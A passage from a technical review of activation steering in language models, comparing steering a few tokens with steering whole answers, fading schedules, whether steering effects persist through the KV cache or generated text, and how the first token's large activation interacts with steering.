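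The rule is approximate because steering also changes the attention weights. Zhu and Zhu's bound on the resulting error is proportional to the change in attention score that $r$ causes. The bound also grows with the squares of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, so the guarantee is weakest when steering one token replaces a lot of steering.

Each value of $\beta^*$ also applies to only one query. As an answer grows, steering throughout it adds tokens to $S$, while the last prompt token probably receives a smaller share of attention. If the total share on $S$ rose to 0.8 and the last prompt token's share fell to 0.01, $\beta^*$ would rise from 1 to 8, so no constant coefficient at that one token can match continued steering at every step.

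In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1 with steering one token at various strengths. Of the one-token strengths they tried, $\beta^*$ gave the smallest average difference in attention output over 100 harmful requests. They don't use $\beta^*$ to set coefficients in the behavioural tests, because imitating continued steering perfectly could also reproduce the damage it does.

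### How Zhu and Zhu tested short spans

They tested four models, Qwen3 1.7B and 14B from Alibaba and OLMo 3 7B and 32B, on five tasks.

| Task | What counts as success | Test of other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing a harmful request, or answering harmlessly | MMLU-Pro |
| Sentiment | Clearly positive text in response to negative input | MMLU-Pro |
| Politeness | A courteous reply to impolite input | MMLU-Pro |
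| Boxed answer | Ending a maths solution with the answer in a LaTeX box | MATH-500 accuracy |
| Plain answer | Ending a maths solution with the answer in plain text | MATH-500 accuracy |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer succeeded.

For safety, sentiment and politeness, Zhu and Zhu computed each vector from 100 positive and 100 negative examples. For the formats, they used 50 maths problems with and without the format instruction. They always read the activations at the last prompt token, where Prefix Steering also begins.

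They scaled each vector to length 1 and set the coefficient to $s$ times the average length of the residual stream, with $s$ equal to 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. At $s = 10$, the added vector is about ten times as long as the activation it modifies. They tried each value of $s$ at nine layers, from 10% to 90% of the way up the model, for a total of 36 combinations. On 50 tuning examples, they chose the combination with the strongest effect among those that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's ability score.

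If the unsteered model answered 50% of exam questions correctly, for example, any setting that scored at least 40% would qualify. Qualifying settings are then compared only on the strength of their effect, so one that scored 41% would beat one that scored 49% if its effect was slightly stronger. The coefficients are also a factor of ten apart, so a schedule that works best at 0.3 would have to use 0.1 or 1.

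Besides ordinary addition, Zhu and Zhu tested COAST, which rotates each activation to a chosen angle from the steering vector. The rotation keeps the activation's length unchanged and is designed to disturb other features as little as possible. They tried five angles, from 10 to 90 degrees.

### What the short spans achieved

Across the models and tasks Zhu and Zhu tested, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and preserved more of the model's other abilities. In some cases, steering the whole answer had a stronger effect. The size of each advantage is hard to judge because they report the scores as plots and describe the results in words.

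They studied span length most closely for safety on OLMo 3 7B. Steering only a few tokens produced most of the effect, and longer spans added a little more but reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy further. Raising the coefficient partly made up for a shorter span. With continued steering, a larger coefficient added little safety and did substantial damage.

Prompting competed well with steering on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering had a stronger effect on safety and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already prefer to box mathematical answers, so they would do it without being told. Making them avoid the box means overcoming that habit, which steering seems to do better than a sentence in the prompt. However, the prompts were very short, such as "Respond politely and respectfully." Bao and colleagues used steering prompts that averaged 93 tokens in their comparison on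 AxBench, and longer prompts might have done better here.

The formatting tasks are the hardest test of steering only a short span, because the model must first write out its reasoning, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens, before it reaches the line that is scored. Steering a short span still influenced that line, which we wouldn't expect from the argument about refusals alone.

The safety results need a more cautious reading. The judge accepts either a refusal or a harmless answer, so the score doesn't show whether the model refused or answered a milder question. Zhu and Zhu also tested only whether the vector could bring out the desired behaviour, so the results don't show how often a model steered for safety would refuse ordinary requests.

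### Schedules that fade

Instead of stopping abruptly, the code can reduce the coefficient as the answer proceeds. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used a fading schedule to make Gemma-2 models solve maths problems step by step. With a constant coefficient, steering along a sparse-autoencoder feature often made the model repeat a single word, such as "Since Since Since". Xie therefore used

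$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \omega t)^k}$$

where $\alpha$ is the starting coefficient, $t$ counts generation steps from 0, $\omega$ is the rate of decay and $k$ sets how steeply the coefficient falls. After adding the vector, Xie normally rescales the activation to its original length.

On the maths problems, the coefficient started at 600 for Gemma-2-2B and 400 for Gemma-2-9B, with $k$ equal to 3 or 4, and fell to about 1 after eight or nine steps. A decay rate of 1 with $k = 3$ roughly fits this. With those values, the coefficient falls from 600 to 75 at the second step and 22 at the third, and the first step accounts for about 83% of the total steering added.

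Zhu and Zhu included a much slower schedule in their comparison, an exponential decay with a time constant of 128 tokens. The table shows what percentage of the starting coefficient remains at different steps.

| Schedule | Step 0 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 128 | Step 511 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix Steering, one token | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix Steering, five tokens | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
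| Xie, $k = 3$, decay rate 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential decay | 100 | 97 | 94 | 37 | 2 |
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So although both schedules decay, Xie's is almost one-token steering, while the exponential schedule is closer to steering the first hundred or so tokens. Xie also found that steering along the feature worked much like adding a guiding token to the prompt, which fits the theorem that editing a single token can replace adding one.

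Xie kept the steering coefficient constant, rather than fading it, for formatting instructions such as IFEval's requirement to answer in lower case. A difference-in-means vector produced lower-case answers 95.6% of the time with no written instruction, compared with 80.0% when the prompt asked for lower case. A model can break a rule like this at any word, whereas step-by-step reasoning tends to continue once it has begun. Zhu and Zhu's formatting tasks concern only the last line, so they don't show whether steering a short span could enforce a rule on every word.

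Dynamic activation composition, a 2024 method by Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, lets the model's own predictions set the strength $c_t$ at each step $t$. The code computes the next-token probabilities without steering and again with steering at a maximum strength $c_{\max}$. It keeps only the likeliest tokens from the two lists and measures the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical:

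$$c_t = \min\big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_t^{\,0} \,\|\, \tilde p_t^{\,c_{\max}}),\; c_{\max}\big\}$$

With $c_{\max} = 2$, a divergence of 0.3 gives a strength of 0.3, and a divergence of 5 gives a strength of 2. The formula gives no extra weight to early tokens, yet Zhu and Zhu note that its inventors found the steering concentrated near the start. This is probably because once an answer has begun in German, for example, the unsteered model would also continue in German, so the two distributions agree. The drawback is the extra computation at each generated token, which Prefix Steering avoids.

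On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering only the first one or five tokens with constant steering, linear and exponential decay, dynamic activation composition, and adaptive activation steering, which uses a trained probe to steer harder when the current activation shows less of the desired behaviour. Several of the other methods had a stronger effect than the short spans on some tasks, but none consistently both strengthened the effect and better preserved other abilities. Steering five tokens had a stronger effect than steering one, but generally preserved less ability.

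The comparison may slightly favour the short spans, because Zhu and Zhu tuned the strength of Prefix Steering on their own tasks but took the main constants for the two adaptive methods from the original papers, which used other models.

### Can an ordinary vector move to a few tokens?

Bao and colleagues use prompt-only vectors that need special training. They say that full-sequence vectors, including differences in means, "cannot be trivially converted" into prompt-only ones. Zhu and Zhu seem to make this conversion directly, since the one-token form of Prefix Steering adds a difference in means only at the last prompt token.

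One of the two reasons Bao and colleagues give is that the two kinds of vector work differently, and they cite the low cosine similarities between them as evidence. But those similarities compare trained vectors. A difference-in-means vector isn't trained for any set of tokens, so the similarities don't show that it would fail at the end of the prompt.

For a difference in means, where the researcher reads the activations probably matters more. AxBench reads them across whole texts, while Zhu and Zhu read them at the token where their steering starts. Belitsky and colleagues found that reading and steering at the same place usually helped when they edited the cache. Bao and colleagues also steer the first two tokens of the prompt, including the BOS token, where a vector read at the end of the prompt has no obvious meaning.

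Their other reason is that someone converting a vector would have to search for a coefficient. Zhu and Zhu accept this extra work and test 36 combinations of layer and strength for each model and task. The rule for $\beta^*$ shows why keeping the old coefficient would usually fail. In the worked example, moving a vector from many tokens to one without changing its strength would leave only a tenth of the intended effect on the attention output.

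The tasks also differ. On AxBench, a model might have to mention biochemical compounds while answering a question about the colours of Christmas. The opening words of a normal answer don't lead to that topic, so the vector has to introduce it and keep it present. A chat model already refuses, writes politely and boxes answers, so steering the first few tokens may be enough to select one of these behaviours. Difference-in-means vectors are also weak on AxBench even when added to every token, so there is little effect to carry over to later tokens.

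Untrained vectors added at the end of a prompt may be able to introduce a topic, as in Jorgensen and colleagues' fairy story, though they may have repeated the edit at every step. A direct test would be to compute AxBench's difference-in-means vectors at the last prompt token, add them there and search for a new coefficient. Until someone runs it, the evidence for reusing ordinary vectors on only a few tokens covers refusal, tone and answer format, but not arbitrary topics.

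## Whether the effect lasts after steering stops

Prompt-only and short-span steering work only if a vector still has an effect long after the code stops adding it. Zhu and Zhu found that steering one to five tokens could influence the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. They name a lasting internal state and the generated text as possible explanations, but their experiments don't show how the effect lasted.

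Only the text and the KV cache carry over from one forward pass to the next, so any effect that lasts after steering stops must come through one or both of them. A lasting internal state would have to be in the cache. The effect may instead fade.

### What each possibility predicts for a long reply

If the cache carries the effect, its strength depends on how much later tokens attend to the steered ones. For example, if the code steers only the last token of a 20-token prompt and the model attends equally to every token, that token receives 0.8% of the attention after 100 generated tokens and 0.02% after 4,000. Real attention is uneven, so the decline could be much slower.

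If the effect lasts because the model is continuing text it wrote while steered, steering could affect thousands of later tokens, and removing the edits from the cache would make no difference. This should hold only for behaviours that earlier text makes more likely. A reply that begins in German will probably continue in German, but giving one telephone number does little to make a second more likely.

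If the effect fades, a reply of several thousand tokens would begin like a steered answer and end like an unsteered one. The possibilities can also combine. For instance, an edit in the cache might determine the first sentence, and the text already generated might then determine what follows.

Short replies can't distinguish between these possibilities, because every token in them is close to the steered tokens. Gao and colleagues generated at most 32 tokens, Jorgensen and colleagues 80, and AxBench 128.

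### Running the same text with and without the edits

A replay can separate the cache from the text. A researcher generates an answer with steering, then runs the prompt and that exact answer through the model twice. In one run, the code adds the vector at the same tokens as before. In the other, it adds nothing. At every later token $y_t$, the researcher compares the two probabilities:

$$R_t = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{clean}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

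Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Both runs contain the same words, so if the code does not steer the token that predicts $y_t$, only the edited cache entries can move the ratio away from 1. A ratio near 1 means that the cache has little effect. In that case, if the behaviour is still present, the text must be sustaining it; otherwise, the effect has faded.

A fuller experiment would also let the model continue freely. The researcher would prepare 1,000 tokens of text with and without steering, combine each with an edited or a clean prompt cache, and check the next 1,000 tokens for the steered behaviour. The table shows where that behaviour would appear.

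| Text so far | Prompt cache | If the cache carries the effect | If the text carries it | If it fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | Edited | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steered | Clean | No | Yes | No |
| Unsteered | Edited | Yes | No | No |
| Unsteered | Clean | No | No | No |

### Long reasoning in VERS

Ihor Vitenko ran a replay of this kind in *VERS*, which steers reasoning models at paragraph breaks. Its vector pushes the model to continue a solution instead of stopping to check it, which shortens the reasoning.

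Vitenko first tested whether repeated steering wears off during a long answer. Qwen3-1.7B answered 120 questions, mostly school-level maths problems, using up to 6,144 tokens for each answer. It answered them without steering, with the vector added at every paragraph break, and with a random vector of the same length added at the same places. The table shows how many paragraphs began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait" or "Hmm".

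| Paragraph | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th–15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16th–20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st–30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The vector suppressed doubt as well at the 50th paragraph as at the first. The random vector had almost no effect, so the vector's direction matters, not just the disturbance it causes. The steered answers also became less repetitive as they went on. But the count includes only English expressions of doubt, and in other VERS experiments the model sometimes checked its work in Chinese or without expressing doubt. Steered answers are also shorter, so fewer reach a 40th paragraph.

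Because the code never stopped steering, this experiment shows that a vector can keep working while the code keeps adding it, but not that its effect lasts after steering stops. Another VERS experiment varied when steering started. On 200 harder questions, where unsteered answers averaged 3,856 tokens, steering from the first paragraph break shortened answers by 48.6%, and steering from the 1,024th token shortened them by 44.2%. Steering could therefore still reduce the model's self-checking after a thousand tokens of ordinary reasoning, which counts against the idea that the opening always determines how the rest of the answer goes.

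### The replay of 789 answers

Vitenko replayed 789 steered answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in total. About 1% of the tokens came right after a steered paragraph break, where the vector acted directly, and their probabilities in the two runs differed by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For these, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2, and 30 of the 1.9 million were above 10.

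Given the same text, the edited cache entries made very little difference to almost every word. Vitenko wanted to check whether repeated edits at paragraph breaks build up in the cache and gradually distort the answer, and this is good evidence that they don't.

The replay is weaker evidence that the edited entries have no influence on doubt. Whether a paragraph expresses doubt is usually settled at its first word. In unsteered answers, 96% of the doubt paragraphs opened with one of eight words such as "Wait" or "But". In the replay, the vector acted directly on the first word of every paragraph, which hid any smaller contribution from earlier edits. Steering the first ten paragraph breaks but not the eleventh would show whether earlier edits contribute.

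Small changes could also add up across an answer. A ratio of 1.004 rounds to 1.00, but if it occurred at each of 2,400 tokens, the whole answer would be more than 14,000 times as likely with the edits as without them. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, so the real total may be far smaller. The average of $\log R_t$ would show how much the changes add up. The steered model chose the words, so this average estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two runs.

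One VERS experiment stops steering, but it looks only at the next paragraph, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts beyond that. Vitenko made a single edit at a paragraph break, at a quarter of the usual strength, and let the model write 60 more tokens. An edit towards doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. With a random vector, the share was 6.5%.

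### Why edits to the prompt may last longer

The replay is weak evidence about prompt-only steering, which edits different tokens with different vectors. A paragraph break in the middle of an answer is one of dozens, so later tokens may attend to it less than to the closing tokens of a prompt.

The vectors also differ in purpose. The VERS vector concerns the model's next step, since it comes from edited descriptions of what the model is about to write. Bao and colleagues trained their prompt-only vectors on whole answers, but even these had little effect on the two smaller models when the prompt was about 1,000 tokens long.

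Another difference is depth. VERS adds its vector at the output of layer 20 of 28, so it changes cached keys and values only in about the top 30% of the model's layers. An edit at a lower layer changes them in many more layers. Cache-editing experiments suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

### Editing only the cache

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, processed a system message in advance, stored its keys and values, and loaded them in place of the text. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B answered 700 questions exactly as they did with the message in the prompt. Causal attention guarantees this result, apart from rounding. A written instruction can affect an answer only through its own cache entries and the words that follow from them. Edited cache entries can therefore keep affecting the answer in the same way as a written prompt.

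Pustovit then changed the stored values to steer the models towards defensive programming, meaning code that checks its inputs and handles errors. He ran each model on 30 pairs of good and bad code examples, subtracted the values, and added the difference to the cache before the model wrote anything:

$$V_{\text{steered}} = V_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}})$$

He left the keys unchanged because changing both keys and values at $\alpha = 1$ reduced the share of syntactically valid outputs to 27%. These models encode a token's position by rotating its key but not its value, so adding keys from different positions produces a meaningless result. Ordinary steering avoids this problem because it changes the residual stream before the model computes and rotates the key.

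Changing only the cached values raised the score for defensive code on 15 programming tasks from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9 on Qwen and from 1.47 to 2.47 on Llama. All the outputs were syntactically valid. Putting the examples in the prompt as text raised the scores to 3.67 and 3.80, so editing the cache achieved about 43% of that gain on each model. Nothing edited the answer, so the effect must have come through the cache. The scores come from matching patterns in the code, and Pustovit chose the best strength on the same 15 tasks, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

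When Pustovit edited only some of the layers, the middle third accounted for the whole effect on Qwen and most of it on Llama. Editing the last third did almost nothing. The score on Qwen was 0.67, against 0.60 without steering, and the score on Llama did not change. VERS edits the cache at almost exactly those last layers, in a smaller model of the same family as his Qwen. Its edits may have had little effect because they came too late in the model, and a vector added at an earlier layer might leave a stronger trace.

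Belitsky and colleagues show that editing the cache at a single token can affect a reply for several hundred tokens. They built their vectors from worked examples with and without step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over four benchmarks, steered replies were 225 to 329 tokens long, depending on the model, compared with 74 to 160 without steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit increased the average from 156 tokens to 297. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt gave averages of 162 to 211 tokens across the models.

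A longer reply doesn't show that the cache was still affecting the text at the end. The edit may have produced a first step of reasoning, and a second step may have followed naturally from that text. In a test of particular reasoning styles, every reply steered towards analogies opened with "Just like", which fits this explanation. There is no replay with a clean cache to settle whether the cache was still having an effect.

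In the same test, Belitsky and colleagues tried five styles on a 360-million-parameter model, with 20 questions for each. The model followed the numbered-step and cause-and-effect styles 95% of the time and the analogy style 90% of the time. It followed a style that labels each premise and inference in square brackets only 15% of the time. Most replies steered toward the bracketed style showed traces of it, such as an opening word in brackets, but then continued as ordinary prose. The edit affected the beginning of the answer, and neither the cache nor the text kept the style going. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that the style is rare in the model's training data. If so, the bracketed word would have done little to make the model continue in that format.

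### Whether an edit becomes a lasting state

Zhu and Zhu's idea of a lasting internal state suggests that steering might do more than leave a vector in the cache. It might change what the model represents about its situation, after which the original vector would no longer matter. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests a version of this idea within a single forward pass. The experiment adds a vector at one layer and subtracts it at a later one, but keeps what the layers in between computed from it. If those layers had already produced a state that no longer depended on the vector, the steered behaviour would persist after the subtraction.

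In all 14 cases, seven vectors in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, subtracting the vector removed the steering effect unless the subtraction came late in the model, at about layer 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The tasks were short lexical ones, so the results give little direct evidence about whether the effect lasts over many tokens. But they suggest that, through most of the layers, what the cache stores about an edit is mainly the vector itself, as transformed by the key and value matrices, and not a new state that the vector caused.

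### What steered text carries

To isolate the effect of the text, a researcher can give a steered answer to an unsteered model. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) did this in *LLM Self-Recognition* while developing a way to mark a model's output so that the model's owner can later identify it. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at every generation step, for up to 512 tokens, with a random vector in which 99.7% of the entries were zero. They then ran the finished text through the unsteered model and measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the vector.

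When an unsteered model with a clean cache read the steered text, its activations pointed slightly towards the vector that had steered the text, and not towards other random vectors. The words alone must therefore carry some trace of the vector. With two candidate vectors, picking the one more similar to the activations identified the right vector for 62.9% of single tokens and, by majority vote, for 84.6% of whole texts. After another model had heavily paraphrased the text, the vote was still right 77.8% of the time.

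The trace seems to be specific to the model family. A classifier trained on Llama's activations could tell the two vectors apart with high accuracy when Llama had written the text, but its accuracy fell to roughly chance when a Ministral model had. Ardoin and colleagues found no obvious sign of the steering in the wording.

The similarity also increased with position in the text. The earliest tokens were hardest to classify, with accuracy close to chance, and later ones approached the accuracy of the majority vote. Ardoin and colleagues point out that later tokens encode more context, since each activation depends on all the tokens before it. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each steered word makes the following words more strongly steered.

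A simplified calculation shows that this alone could produce the increase. Suppose the activation at position $n$ behaves like an average over the first $n$ tokens, and each token contributes the same small amount $s$ along the vector plus independent noise of size $\sigma$. The noise shrinks as more tokens enter the average, so the cosine similarity is

$$\cos_n = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

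If the noise is 50 times as large as the signal, the similarity is 0.04 at the fifth token and 0.41 at the 500th, even though the 500th token is no more steered than the fifth. Real activations aren't simple averages, but the example shows why a rising curve alone doesn't establish that steering accumulates. To separate the explanations, one could cut 50-token passages from the beginning and end of each text and run them through the model on their own. If the text becomes more strongly steered as it goes on, the late passages should score higher.

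Even if they did, the steering in this experiment continued to the last token. To show that text sustains an effect, Ardoin and colleagues would have had to stop steering at, say, the 100th token and track the similarity over the remaining 412. The vector was also random and did not represent any particular behaviour. Its trace in the text may be large enough to detect but too small to change what the model writes next.

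Vitenko found a stronger trace in text written with a vector that does change behaviour, but he found it by training on the text. He had Qwen3-8B write steered and unsteered solutions to 6,268 maths problems, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the shortest correct steered solution to each problem and another on the shortest correct unsteered one. Without any steering, the copy trained on steered solutions used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 new problems, while the other used only 0.2% fewer. The steered text therefore contains enough of the shorter style for a model to learn it. This doesn't tell us how strongly steered text affects the rest of a single answer, because training on thousands of solutions is very different from continuing from a previous paragraph.

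### Steering through a long conversation

Steering can also affect later turns of a conversation, because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next one. If the server keeps its cache between turns, steering the generated tokens leaves edited cache entries for every earlier answer. If it rebuilds the cache at each turn and steers only the new answer, the entries for earlier answers are unedited. The same method can therefore act differently from the second turn onwards, depending on how the server stores conversations.

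According to *VERS*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt-Activation Duality* that output becomes incoherent after a few turns when steering edits the state at every token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar decline over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B. The first turn was an ordinary steering test on five AxBench concepts, and the other 19 were fixed follow-up questions that the model could answer only by remembering the conversation. The cache persisted across all 20 turns. The table shows the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept.

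| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own steering method | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-ACT, another steering method | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36% | 10% |

Contrastive activation addition collapsed because the model got stuck repeating itself. With the paper's own method, the share of replies containing the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so its losses came from less fluent text. The system prompt also lost some of its influence, which fits the idea that fixed entries at the start of the context matter less as the context grows.

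Either the edited cache or the text itself could be causing the repetition. Once one reply contains a loop, that reply stays in the context for every later turn, and the model may copy the loop with or without edits. A version of the replay could separate the two causes. After each turn, the software would discard the cache entries for the new answer and process that answer again without steering. The text would be the cause if the loops continued, and the edited entries would be the cause if they stopped. In the second case, reprocessing would also be a practical fix, since it takes only one parallel pass over the latest answer. The comparison also puts the weaker methods at a disadvantage, because every method's settings came from the first turn, and a smaller coefficient might have lasted longer.

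Continuous steering can also cause repetition within a single text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), an OLMo model wrote 100 stories while being steered towards social events, such as people meeting or talking. The social score rose by 17 percentage points at the lower of two strengths. At twice that strength it rose by 26 points, but 8 of the stories had disruptive repetition, 5 degenerated and 7 contained no events. Similarly, when Vitenko steered a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with the VERS vector at twice the usual strength for the small model, 39% of answers ran to the token limit.

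At its normal strength, VERS did not cause this kind of damage even in answers of more than 2,000 tokens. Vitenko suggests this is because it edits only 3% to 5% of the tokens. That would also explain why the models did much worse in the conversation tests, where the code steers continuously, though those tests used different vectors and behaviours. Running one vector over the same 20 turns at every token, at every paragraph break, and at only the first few tokens would show how much the number of edits matters.

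## What happens at the beginning-of-sequence token

Full-sequence steering edits the first token of the text, which in many models is the BOS token. Prompt-only steering also edits it when the steered span covers the whole prompt or the prompt's opening. Generated-token steering and short-span steering do not edit it, because they start at the end of the prompt or later.

### A long activation that many tokens attend to

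Attention weights sum to one, so an attention head must still put its weight somewhere when nothing in the text is relevant. That weight often goes to the first token, which every later token can attend to. Researchers call a token that collects attention this way an attention sink.

The first token's activation can also have a much larger norm (length) than the activations of other tokens. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured residual stream norms in seven models on ten collections of text, including news, code and scientific papers. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the norms divided by their average) at a layer three-quarters of the way up each model.

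| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

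In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token's norms follow a different distribution from those of later tokens and can be disproportionately large. The norms settle after the first few tokens. Pooling all the prompt tokens mixes these large early norms with those of ordinary text, which is why the values in the middle column are so large. Norms over generated tokens are much steadier, except in the base Llama model, which has had no chat training. In most of the chat models, they barely change from one position to the next.

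Gemma's norms vary a lot even at the last prompt token, from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to Gemma's design, which normalises the output of each attention and MLP block before adding it to the residual stream. They don't report the same disproportionately large norm at the first token for Gemma, so the estimates below apply only to Llama and Qwen.

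### How much of the first token a steering vector makes up

The coefficients of variation allow a rough estimate of the first token's length. Suppose a prompt has $N$ tokens, all of length 1 except the first, which has length $R$. The coefficient of variation is then

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{(R-1)\sqrt{N-1}}{N-1+R}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a value of 1.40 gives an $R$ of about 14, 17 or 23 for prompts of 50, 100 or 200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a value of 4.788 gives about 109, 94 or 104 for the same lengths. These estimates assume that a single token causes all the variation. If several early tokens are long, each would be shorter than estimated.

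The next table shows what share of the steered activation comes from the steering vector when $R$ is 17 for Llama and 100 for Qwen. The share is the vector's length divided by the sum of the vector's length and the activation's length.

| Length of the steering vector | Ordinary token | First token, Llama | First token, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 37% | 9% |

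Adding a steering vector that is as long as an ordinary token's activation and perpendicular to it rotates that activation by 45 degrees. The same vector rotates the first token's activation, which is much longer, by about 3 degrees in Llama and less than 1 degree in Qwen. Direction matters most because the model normalises the residual stream before computing keys and values, which removes most of the information about length.

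### What a constant vector does to an attention sink

An edit to the first token could be especially harmful because so many later tokens attend to it, in every layer above the edit. But under ordinary addition, the length of the first token's activation reduces the edit's effect. In Llama, adding a vector of length 1 changes the first token's value by about a seventeenth as much as an ordinary token's. If the first token receives 60% of a later token's attention and ordinary tokens share the other 40%, it supplies only about 8% of the steering that reaches the later token through attention. In Qwen, it supplies about 1.5%. The first token becomes more sensitive as the coefficient grows, and a vector of length 10 rotates Llama's first token by about 30 degrees.

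A constant vector can still change how much attention the sink receives. Without normalisation, steering every token multiplies all the attention weights by the same factor, which cancels. If the model first divides each activation by its length $r_i$, the factor for a fairly short vector becomes approximately

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{c\; q^\top W_K v}{r_i \sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The factor now depends on the token. If it is $F$ at ordinary tokens, it is $F^{1/17}$ at Llama's first token, which is close to 1. When $F$ is 0.5, the first token's share of attention rises from 60% to 74%. When $F$ is 2, it falls to 44%. The vector moves attention towards or away from the first token because it changes the other tokens' keys much more than the first token's key.

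Bao and colleagues saw tokens attend heavily to the BOS token under a full-sequence vector, which fits the first case. But their example came from Gemma-2-2B, and steering also changes the query, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Leaving the first token out of the mask would barely help. Its factor would rise from 0.96 to exactly 1, and its share of attention from 74% to 75%. To avoid the shift, a researcher would have to steer fewer of the other tokens or use a smaller coefficient.

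### Averages that include the first token

A steering coefficient based on the average length of activations can come out too large. Zhu and Zhu, for example, set their coefficients as multiples of the average length of the residual stream, and the result of such a rule depends on whether the average includes the first token. In a 20-token prompt where the first token's activation has length 17 and the other 19 have length 1, the average is 1.8. If the first has length 100, the average is about 6, and a researcher who meant to add a vector as long as an ordinary activation would add one six times as long.

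The error shrinks as prompts get longer. With 1,000 tokens, the average is 1.02 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Aparin and Gaintseva also found that early tokens mattered less when they pooled more of the prompt. Searching over coefficients corrects the error for the prompts used in the search, but the chosen multiple may not carry over to another model. Using the median norm, or the average over generated tokens, avoids the problem.

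Aparin and Gaintseva calibrate their constant coefficients differently. They search for the coefficient that gives a chosen average cosine similarity between the steered activations and the vector. A single token can't distort this average much, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1. For example, if the first token stays at 0 and the other 19 reach 0.5, the average is 0.475.

The first token can also distort the vector itself. Some difference-in-means methods average activations over whole texts. If the texts with the behaviour have 100 tokens and the others have 80, the first token makes up 1/100 of one average and 1/80 of the other. Subtracting the averages leaves a trace of the first token's activation with length

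$$R\left(\frac{1}{80} - \frac{1}{100}\right)$$

The trace has a length of about 0.04 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen, in units where an ordinary activation has length 1. It reflects only the difference in text length, not the behaviour. Reading the activations at the last token, as Aparin and Gaintseva do, prevents the trace, and so does leaving the first token out of the averages.

### Rules that scale with the norm

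Long activations are no protection against steering rules that scale the edit to each token. One of the rules that Aparin and Gaintseva compare adds just enough of the vector to give every token the same cosine similarity $\gamma$ with it. If a token has length $r$ and its original similarity is $c_0$, the coefficient is

$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c_0^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c_0\right)$$

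When a token's activation is at right angles to the steering vector and the target cosine similarity is 0.7, the coefficient is 0.98 times the activation's length. That is about 1 at an ordinary token, 17 at Llama's first token and 98 at Qwen's. Another rule, spherical steering, rotates the activation to the same direction without changing its length.

Both rules turn a first token that is perpendicular to the steering vector by 44 degrees, as they would any other perpendicular token. If this token, the attention sink, receives 60% of the attention, it supplies about 60% of the steering that later tokens take in through attention. Under constant addition, which hardly affects the first token, it would supply 8%. *VERS* also scales its edits to the length of each token's activation vector, but it avoids this problem because it steers only paragraph breaks.

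Aparin and Gaintseva found that spherical steering damages fluency at high strength. They measured fluency as the steered models' perplexity on passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With a target similarity of 0.7, making the rotated activations 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the steering tasks by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less room for other information.

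The first token may have contributed to the damage, since the model did not generate the passages in this test and the code presumably steered them from the beginning. But the experiment changes the activation lengths at all steered tokens together, so it can't isolate the first token's contribution.

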